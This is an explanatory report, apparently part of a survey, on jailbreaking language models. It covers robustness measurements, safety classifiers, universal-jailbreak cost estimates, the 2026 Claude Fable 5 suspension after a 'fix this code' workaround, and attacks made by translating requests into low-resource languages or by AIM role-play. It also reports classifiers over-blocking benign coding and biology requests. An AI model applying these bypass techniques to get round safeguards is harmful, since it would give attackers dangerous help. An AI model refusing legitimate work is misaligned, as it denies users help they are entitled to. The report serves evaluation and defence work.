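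The testers measure effort by how long an expert needs to find an attack that achieves a high rate of compliance. In the best-known result, they attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes because an already public attack worked on it. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The two attacks performed similarly.

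| Comparison | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers' skill and prior knowledge. The 10-minute figure partly reflects the public attacks available at the time, and two systems are too few to establish a general trend. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because the answers might be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

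The increase in effort was largely confined to biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. Jailbreaking the same model on other subjects took minutes, as the second row of the table shows. Companies may have started with biological misuse partly because requests with few legitimate uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary customers. Even within a protected category, AISI found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Open-weight models have improved much less, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing and switch off any separate monitor.

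These results bear on the 2023 argument about scale. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). More capable models were slightly more robust, but Davies points out that the trend was far too small to explain a 40-fold change, and credits deliberate investment by companies. AISI does share Wei and colleagues' concern about monitors that are weaker than the model they guard.

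### Safety classifiers as a second layer

Much of that investment went into safety classifiers. A classifier may check the user's message, the model's reply or both together, and it blocks the exchange if its estimate of harm passes a threshold. Some newer classifiers read the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Timm and colleagues expect that these classifiers will often be harder to bypass than filters that read only the text, because they use the model's internal representation of what it is writing.

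A second layer helps because one prompt has to defeat both layers. Suppose a jailbreak gets the film model to reveal an ending 20% of the time, and a classifier misses 5% of such replies. If the two failures were independent, 1% of attempts would succeed. In practice they often aren't independent, since an unfamiliar format can confuse both layers. But a disguise that fools the classifier can also make the request hard for the main model to follow, which limits the attacker's choices.

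Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested a range of jailbreaks against classifiers that Anthropic had deployed. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers, but one found by automated search usually did, with little loss of the model's ability.

Classifiers also let a company offer the same model with different levels of protection. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

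A classifier with a cautious threshold also blocks harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version, Fable 5.1, acknowledges that its classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses. The company had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks than its predecessors. A model's resistance to jailbreaks is therefore hard to judge without knowing how many ordinary users its safeguards block.

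### The FAR.AI leaderboard

There is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to provide one by running the same attacks on flagship models from four companies and estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model.

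Timm and colleagues started with 67 jailbreak components, most of them adapted from public sources. They included ways to frame a request, additions such as a persona, encodings, and fixed follow-up messages. These components can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand from components that had worked well before, without tailoring the combinations to any model.

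They tested the combinations on 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests were technical questions whose content was itself dangerous, so that a change of stated purpose wouldn't make them harmless. The other half stated a harmful aim more openly. To save money, the researchers tested in three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain, and had to succeed on at least four to continue.
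2. The survivors faced 24 different requests in that domain, and again had to succeed on half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests. A combination counted as universal in that domain if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
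|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found, estimated floor about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found, estimated floor about $14,000 |

These counts include any combination that was universal in at least one domain. Most of the random combinations counted were universal in only one domain, while the expert ones were more often universal in three or more. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal in biology on any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, states that an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain cost $58, but the technical report doesn't support this for biology.

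The counts are also evidence about how attacks transfer between models. Because 385 and 231 add up to 616 and there were only 500 expert combinations, at least 116 of them must have been universal on both Grok and Gemini in some domain. None of the same prompts was universal on the other two models, so an attack that transfers between two weakly defended systems may be useless against a well-defended one.

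Safeguards can improve in one domain alone. Ten expert combinations were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had a similar number of universal jailbreaks or more.

The automatic judge that labelled responses as successes or failures was strict. When the researchers compared its labels with people's on 600 responses, it had wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If its misses were spread evenly, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. The test may therefore have rejected some attacks that would have been useful in practice, including on the two models with a count of zero. However, human reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

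### What a cost floor proves

The $58 and $278 in the table are simple averages, the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also worked out what a careful attacker would pay to find just one. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first success. The expected cost is roughly

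price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

with an adjustment for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. Ten versions of one idea are less useful to the attacker than ten different ideas, because a search that misses one version will probably miss them all.

The cost depends heavily on the method. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's announcement gives $24, but the estimate is $206 for the careful attacker and $954 for one who skips the short test and runs the long one on every combination. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings the researchers tried, so it is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

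A model with no universal jailbreak in the sample has no average cost, so the researchers calculated a lower limit instead. If a share q of all combinations would work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰

This falls below 5% once q is greater than about 0.003. After 1,000 failures, we can be fairly confident that no more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 work, so an attacker drawing them at random should expect to try at least 333. Pricing such a search gives the lower bound of about $14,200 in each domain.

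The floor therefore depends on the size of the test. If the researchers had tried 10,000 combinations without success, the floor would have been about ten times higher, even with the same models. The same $14,200 applies to biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the researchers found no universal jailbreak there either. Two models with the same floor could differ greatly in how hard they are to break.

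The $14,000 figure is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a jailbreak, so a lucky attacker can spend less. If 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, about 3% of attackers would find one within their first ten tries. People can also share a jailbreak, and then only the first person pays to find it.

The largest gap in the estimate is that FAR.AI tested only static attacks, whose prompts are fixed in advance. It left out dynamic attacks, which adjust their prompts based on earlier results, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that dynamic attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static ones tend to stop improving. AISI's testers, who could adapt and spend hours on a single model, had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested up to late 2025. FAR.AI's results are compatible with this. They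 show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted a large sample of known techniques, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not, but they don't show what a determined expert could do.

The conclusion is firmer for the weaker models, because finding a jailbreak proves that one exists. FAR.AI therefore presents its test as a minimum standard that a model can clearly fail, but says that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. It also argues that a gap between companies matters to everyone, because an attacker refused by one model can try another.

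### Models released since July

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since then. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives November 2026 results for several of them. Its benchmarks use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks and report the chance that one attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
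| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but at 1.4%, 50 independent attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. The rates also can't be converted into FAR.AI's costs, because they don't show whether any of the attacks is a universal jailbreak. An average of 1.4% could come from many attacks that each work occasionally, or from one universal jailbreak that works on nearly everything among many attacks that never work.

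Companies' models still differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in late November, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. This is the company's statement about its own model, and it doesn't rule out less severe jailbreaks.

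### The jailbreak tax

Getting an answer is only useful to an attacker if the answer is good. Researchers call the loss of ability under a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". If a model gets a share A₀ of questions right normally and A₁ under a jailbreak, the relative loss is

(A₀ − A₁) / A₀

If the film model correctly answers 80% of questions about film history but only 60% when the same questions are inside a jailbreak, its accuracy has fallen by 20 percentage points, a relative loss of 25%.

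Early studies found that jailbreaking could greatly reduce a model's performance. According to Zhu and colleagues, Souly and colleagues found in 2024 that many published attacks produced responses that looked compliant but were worse than the model's ordinary answers. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using mathematics and biology questions. The performance loss ranged from almost nothing, for fine-tuning and for prompts containing many examples of compliance, to more than 90% for attacks in which another language model rewrote the request. These results offered some reassurance because they suggested that a jailbroken model might be too impaired to help with difficult tasks.

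Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this still held for more capable models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. The questions were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse them, and any fall in accuracy came from the jailbreak. For each jailbreak and set of questions, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would.

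The average relative loss was 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% (7.1 points) for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking level. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker cares about how capable the model is after the loss, so a new model under attack can be more useful to them than an older one working normally.

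Much of the difference came from how well the models could read ciphers. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the request, and a model can't answer a question it can't decode. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The jailbreaks without ciphers also lowered Haiku's performance considerably, but this effect had mostly disappeared by Sonnet 4. Suffixes like those Zou and colleagues developed caused almost no loss of performance on any model, probably because they leave the question itself in plain words. The ability to read encoded text, which left GPT-4 open to Base64 attacks, therefore also improves the answers an attacker gets.

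The comparison between 33.1% and 7.7% somewhat overstates the effect of model size, since only Opus 4.6 had the maximum thinking setting and extended thinking itself reduced the loss. It also doesn't directly overturn the finding of losses above 90%, because those came from attacks that use a second model to rewrite the request, which can change what the question asks. All 28 of Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks applied a fixed template. The newer study shows that the loss from template attacks shrinks as models improve, but not whether the loss from rewriting attacks has shrunk as much.

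Jailbreaks still reduce performance on harder reasoning tasks. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that benefit from multi-step reasoning, and 12.0% on a set that mainly tests recall of biology. Longer jailbreaks also caused larger losses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated prompt competes for the capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then accumulate across steps, though they didn't test this explanation. In a preliminary experiment on a task that required the model to act over many steps, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

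Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case, the structured argument a developer makes that a model is safe enough to release, shouldn't assume that jailbreaks make the model much less capable. They tested only one company's models and used harmless questions as a substitute for harmful ones. But their conclusion fits AISI's experience with real forbidden requests, where universal jailbreaks produced answers about as accurate as those of an unprotected model.

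## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, a single reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for more than two weeks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the restriction as the first use of export-control powers on an AI model. The jailbreak was not universal, and a security expert who read the report on it denied that it was a jailbreak.

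### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Only Fable's safeguards therefore kept the public from using Mythos's hacking ability, which Anthropic rated above that of all but the most skilled human experts.

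Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials, Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

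The export-control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

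On 26 June the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with the new classifier. Fable now passes blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but gives no figure.

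The two sides disagree about the hours before the directive. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without giving details of the threat. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this suspicion in the talks about the jailbreak. Because the jailbreak may not have been the only motive, the directive is poor evidence of how dangerous the government thought the technique was.

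### What the Amazon researchers found

The most detailed public account comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic asked for her opinion of Amazon's report, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

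In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.

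Unlike her account, Anthropic's includes a case in which Fable wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Both may be describing the same material, since testing a patch often requires attempting the attack it should stop. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that this kind of demonstration seemed to be what had alarmed the White House. He added that only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

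Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they didn't already have.

The test is weaker evidence about the technique itself. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities it had seen demonstrated as relatively simple, and a test that every model passes can't show what the strongest one would do with harder code. There, the same request might have led Fable to a flaw that weaker models would miss. Stamos thought the technique was unlikely to extend much further, because nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for every security bug. He said Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

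### Was it a jailbreak?

Under the definition used so far, a jailbreak succeeds if the response fulfils the request that the model refused. Suppose the film model refuses to say how a film ends. A user then writes a plot summary with the wrong ending and asks the model to correct any mistakes. The corrected summary reveals the ending that the model refused to give. But correcting a summary is an ordinary task, and the ending is in any film encyclopedia.

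The argument for calling Amazon's technique a jailbreak is that the model produced the refused information once the request was reworded. A model has to locate a flaw to repair it, so a set of patches can serve as a security review. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process to find vulnerabilities. The technique can have a legitimate use and still be a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks work by giving a forbidden request a respectable purpose, and a definition that excluded them would also exclude most of the persuasion attacks described earlier. Other models' ability to do the task affects the harm done, but not whether the safeguard held.

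Sacks also wrote that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and so could hardly dismiss a way around the barrier as minor.

The opposing argument is that the refusal was the mistake. Anthropic had given Fable a wider safety margin than any earlier model, so its classifiers blocked many requests that were probably harmless. If the security review was a harmless request blocked because of this margin, the researchers bypassed a precaution without reaching anything it was meant to protect. Chouldechova and colleagues' criticism of test sets that contain harmless requests would then apply here too.

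Moussouris takes this view, arguing that defenders find, fix and test bugs every day and that helping them "is not a guardrail bypass". She also thinks no developer can remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing code. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that an attacker who must work backwards from a patch to the flaw, and then build the exploit, gains nothing meaningful over using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

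In early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable's classifiers should block, and it mostly supports the second argument. Fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities counts as benign. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find is "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers sometimes block as a precaution. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which they should block. By that standard, the exploit demonstration looks like a small but real failure of the safeguards. But Anthropic published the list after the dispute, so it doesn't establish what the safeguards were meant to do in June.

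On balance the technique was a jailbreak, but a marginal one. It is hard to say the system was working as intended when it produced the exploit demonstration, but most of the other output was help that Anthropic wanted defenders to have. Anthropic came to a similar view on 30 June, when it classed the jailbreaks of Fable reported so far as "minor", meaning that they reached the safety margin or sometimes ambiguous requests, but never the core harmful behaviour.

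### Should a narrow jailbreak lead to a recall?

Anthropic's defence in June relied heavily on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. It had aimed to limit what people could gain from narrow ones, make universal ones very hard to find, and catch the rest by monitoring, for which it kept customers' data for 30 days. The company said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. It argued that a narrow one shouldn't force the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

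CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's own model card, testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to tasks in which the model acts over many steps. Whether this contradicts Anthropic's statement depends on how many kinds of request a jailbreak must cover to count as universal, and neither industry nor government had an agreed threshold.

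A jailbreak's narrowness is also a poor measure of its harm. A jailbreak that works on one task could still expose an unknown flaw in software that millions of computers run, while a universal one might return only textbook material. Anthropic's better argument was therefore that weaker models could do the same work. If so, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. The withdrawal also took a tool away from defenders, as Stamos and about 100 other security professionals complained in an open letter to the government. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence of their views on the policy but adds little evidence about the technique.

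### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

Sacks publicly demanded only a fix for the jailbreak that Amazon had found. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials privately insisted on safeguards for Fable that can't be bypassed, but the government did not publish such a demand. An Axios report that Willison quotes presents jailbreak-proof models as one option, but says these may be impossible and that the alternative might be "an attitude fix" at Anthropic.

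Many AI security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix exists. CNAS's general explanation is that better training data improves a model or classifier, but no model or classifier generalizes perfectly, so an attacker can search for inputs where it fails. This explanation resembles mismatched generalization.

Requests with both good and bad uses are a further problem that better training wouldn't solve. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same request to repair a piece of code, and one of them plans an attack. A classifier that is given only the text has to treat all 1,000 alike, so it can stop the attacker only by also blocking 999 legitimate users. To tell them apart, a company needs information from outside the request, such as who the user is or what else the account has done. Anthropic relied on users' identities when it restricted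 Mythos to vetted partners, and its monitoring of Fable can show what else an account has done.

Fable returned under an agreement that did not require perfect safeguards. The new classifier still lets through under 1% of attempts to use Amazon's technique, and Anthropic says these yield too little detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

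*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that the model had become more restrictive about coding and wouldn't answer basic biology questions. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objected that routine debugging is defenders' daily work and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos. She added that attackers can use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls don't cover.

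### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

If companies can't prevent every jailbreak, they and governments need a way to decide which ones justify urgent action. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It covers only cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

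An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. They can then raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it. A few days earlier, CNAS had proposed a rival set of criteria that overlaps with Anthropic's.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
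|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many kinds of task does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate criterion |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it still work in long conversations and many-step tasks? | No separate criterion | Depth |

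Capability gain matters most in Anthropic's version, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0, the lowest rating. Amazon's technique, the jailbreak that shut down Fable, would probably receive this rating on the scale Anthropic helped to write. It would score high on discoverability, since it was a plain request in ordinary English, and it might work on many programs. But if weaker models can do everything it obtained from Fable, its capability gain is zero and the other scores don't count.

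The rule is still defensible, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's options does little harm. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw before then would have been severe. Today the same output would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Awkwardly, the rule also makes a company's jailbreaks less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even if nobody has fixed anything.

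The proposals also differ over who should do the scoring. Anthropic planned to use its scale to decide its own response to new jailbreaks, and invited researchers to submit them through a reporting programme. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported attack, test it on models from across the industry and base the government's response, from a patch to a withdrawal, on the result. Experience with voluntary reporting supports some outside check. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

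Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The industry-wide rating that the Frontier Model Forum proposed on 10 November uses criteria similar to the first three in Anthropic's draft. Ferreira compares the rating to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

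## Harmful requests translated into low-resource languages

Translating a harmful request takes little more skill than writing the ordinary English request that Amazon's researchers used to get past Fable's safeguards. In 2023 anyone could translate a forbidden request into Zulu with Google Translate, send it to GPT-4 and translate the reply back. GPT-4 complied slightly more than half the time, though the request used no role-play, encoding or instructions not to refuse. That result is now dated, but developers are still working on the question it raised of how far training a model to refuse in English carries over to other languages.

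### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues translated the 520 AdvBench requests into twelve languages: four with much available text, four with some, and four with little (low-resource languages). They sent each translation to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the responses into English and labelled them by hand. The table shows English, the four low-resource languages and, from each of the other two groups, the language in which GPT-4 complied most often.

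| Language | Group | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | untranslated | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Hindi | high-resource | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Bengali | mid-resource | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Guarani | low-resource | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Hmong | low-resource | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Scots Gaelic | low-resource | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | low-resource | 53% | 17% | 30% |

Yong and colleagues see this as mismatched generalization, since GPT-4 could evidently use these languages but its refusals did not carry over to them. They acknowledge that they showed how the attack works but not why, because OpenAI had not published what GPT-4 was trained on.

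An attacker isn't limited to one language. When the researchers counted a success if any of the four low-resource languages worked, the rate rose to 79%. It helps to compare this with what chance would produce. If the four languages failed independently of one another, the combined rate would be

1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 84%

The measured rate is a little lower than it would be if failures were independent, so failures overlapped slightly. All four languages failed on 109 requests, compared with about 83 under independence. GPT-4 probably recognized some requests as harmful in any language, and others may have translated badly into all four. If the languages had all succeeded on the same requests, combining them would have added nothing to Zulu's 53%. Instead, which language worked varied a good deal from request to request, so if only Zulu had been blocked, many requests would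 still have succeeded in the other languages.

The same calculation gives 29% for the mid-resource group, against a measured 22%, and 13% for the high-resource group, against a measured 11%. Each group had four tries per request, so their combined rates are comparable. The role-play prompt AIM had one try per request and succeeded on 56% of the same requests, a rate that Zulu alone nearly matched. Extra tries were cheap because Google charged two cents to translate 1,000 characters, and its service covered 77 low-resource languages.

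### Why so many answers were unclear

In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of GPT-4's responses neither complied with the request nor refused it. Yong and colleagues report that GPT-4 often just identified the language and translated the request into English. Sometimes it repeated phrases, wrote nonsense, or explained a sensitive word in the request without doing what was asked. It also sometimes misread the request, for instance by taking "script" in the programming sense to mean the script of a play.

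Some of these errors could have come from mistranslating the request before it reached GPT-4. Suppose someone asks the film model how a film ends, and the translation software turns this into a question about how to stop the film. The model explains where the pause button is. A labeller would call that answer unclear, although it fits the question the model received. The researchers did not separate errors caused by mistranslation from those caused by GPT-4's weakness in these languages.

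Leaving out the unclear responses changes the order of the languages. When GPT-4 gave a clear answer, it complied 86% of the time in Hmong, 76% in Zulu, 49% in Scots Gaelic and 47% in Guarani. These shares may be unrepresentative, since simpler requests were probably more likely to get a clear answer. But they suggest that GPT-4 rarely refused in Hmong, and that attacks in that language failed mostly because it was confused. As with Base64, the attack could have become more effective if the model had understood the language better without more safety training.

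The answers that did comply were often coherent and harmful, but those obtained with AIM were more detailed. Yong and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 wrote better in English. This loss of detail is an early example of a jailbreak tax, although they did not measure it.

### MultiJail and its two settings

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, also from October 2023, Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. The test set, MultiJail, draws on the same two sources as the 32 requests that Wei and colleagues used. They defined a low-resource language as one that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages. The term refers to the amount of text, not the number of speakers, so Bengali counts as low-resource despite having about 285 million native speakers.

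The researchers tested the requests in two settings, which later work has sometimes confused. In the "unintentional" setting, the model received only the translated request, as it might from an ordinary speaker of the language. In the "intentional" setting, the researchers added the AIM prompt in English. Google Translate put the responses into English, and GPT-4 then labelled them. In a pilot study, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with human raters' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the share of unsafe responses.

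| Language of the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo, request alone | GPT-4, request alone | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with AIM | GPT-4, with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% | 72% | 28% |
| Three high-resource languages, average | 4.3% | 3.6% | 82% | 40% |
| Three medium-resource languages, average | 11.3% | 4.1% | 81% | 37% |
| Three low-resource languages, average | 14.9% | 10.2% | 79% | 45% |
| Any of the nine languages | 45% | 27% | 99% | 79% |

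Without AIM, both models gave unsafe responses about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, this difference depends heavily on Bengali, which had an unsafe response rate of 28%. Swahili and Javanese were at 8% and 9%, well below Thai at 18%, although Thai has more text online. The pattern is more consistent on GPT-4, where all three low-resource languages had higher rates than every other language.

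With AIM, the amount of text available in a language made little difference. Deng and colleagues suggest that the role-play prompt had the most influence on the model's response. Translation still raised GPT-4's unsafe rate, from 28% in English to an average of 41% in the other languages. Translating the AIM prompt as well weakened the attack. The average unsafe rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages, possibly because the model could not follow such long instructions in them.

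By coincidence, the 79% in the bottom row is almost identical to the combined rate that Yong and colleagues reported for the same version of GPT-4. Their attack used four languages and no jailbreak prompt. The nearest equivalent in MultiJail is the combined rate for its three low-resource languages without AIM, which was 23%.

The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference between 79% and 23%. The two studies' low-resource groups had no language in common, and Yong and colleagues counted Bengali as mid-resource. The results mostly agree for languages that both studies tested. GPT-4 complied with 13% of requests in Bengali in both, and with 3% to 4% in Arabic and Chinese. The choice of requests mattered more when the researchers used AIM, which worked on 56% of the English requests in one study and 28% in the other.

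Deng and colleagues also repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with machine translations. The average unsafe rate was 11.2%, compared with 10.2% for human translations, so using a human translator gave an attacker no advantage across these nine languages.

### Single translated requests since 2023

Newer models are harder to jailbreak by translation alone. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They translated MultiJail requests with Google Translate, translated the results back into English, and kept only the 47 requests that stayed unusually close to the original.

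Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time, with 17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili. Every model's rate was lowest in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few requests, the test could easily have missed a modest gap. Language did significantly affect how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that safeguards have improved, contrasting their results with a rate of 83% for Swahili in the MultiJail study. This comparison doesn't show an improvement in Swahili, because the 83% was measured with AIM. Without AIM, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 8%, which is lower than DeepSeek-V3's 13%. Zulu provides better evidence, because GPT-4 complied with 53% of translated requests in 2023 and no model in the newer study exceeded 17%. The two studies used different requests, so the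 size of the fall is uncertain. Better translations are unlikely to explain the fall, since they should have made the requests easier to understand.

Results from October 2026 show that progress depends on the developer. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports attack success rates for translated requests on a range of open models, including these:

| Language | Qwen-27B | gpt-oss | gemma-31B | Llama-70B | Olmo-32B |
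|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.4% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Arabic | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 13.9% |
| Amharic | 0.6% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Basque | 0.6% | 2.4% | 10.3% | 5.7% | 18.2% |
| Bengali | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 14.0% | 25.1% |
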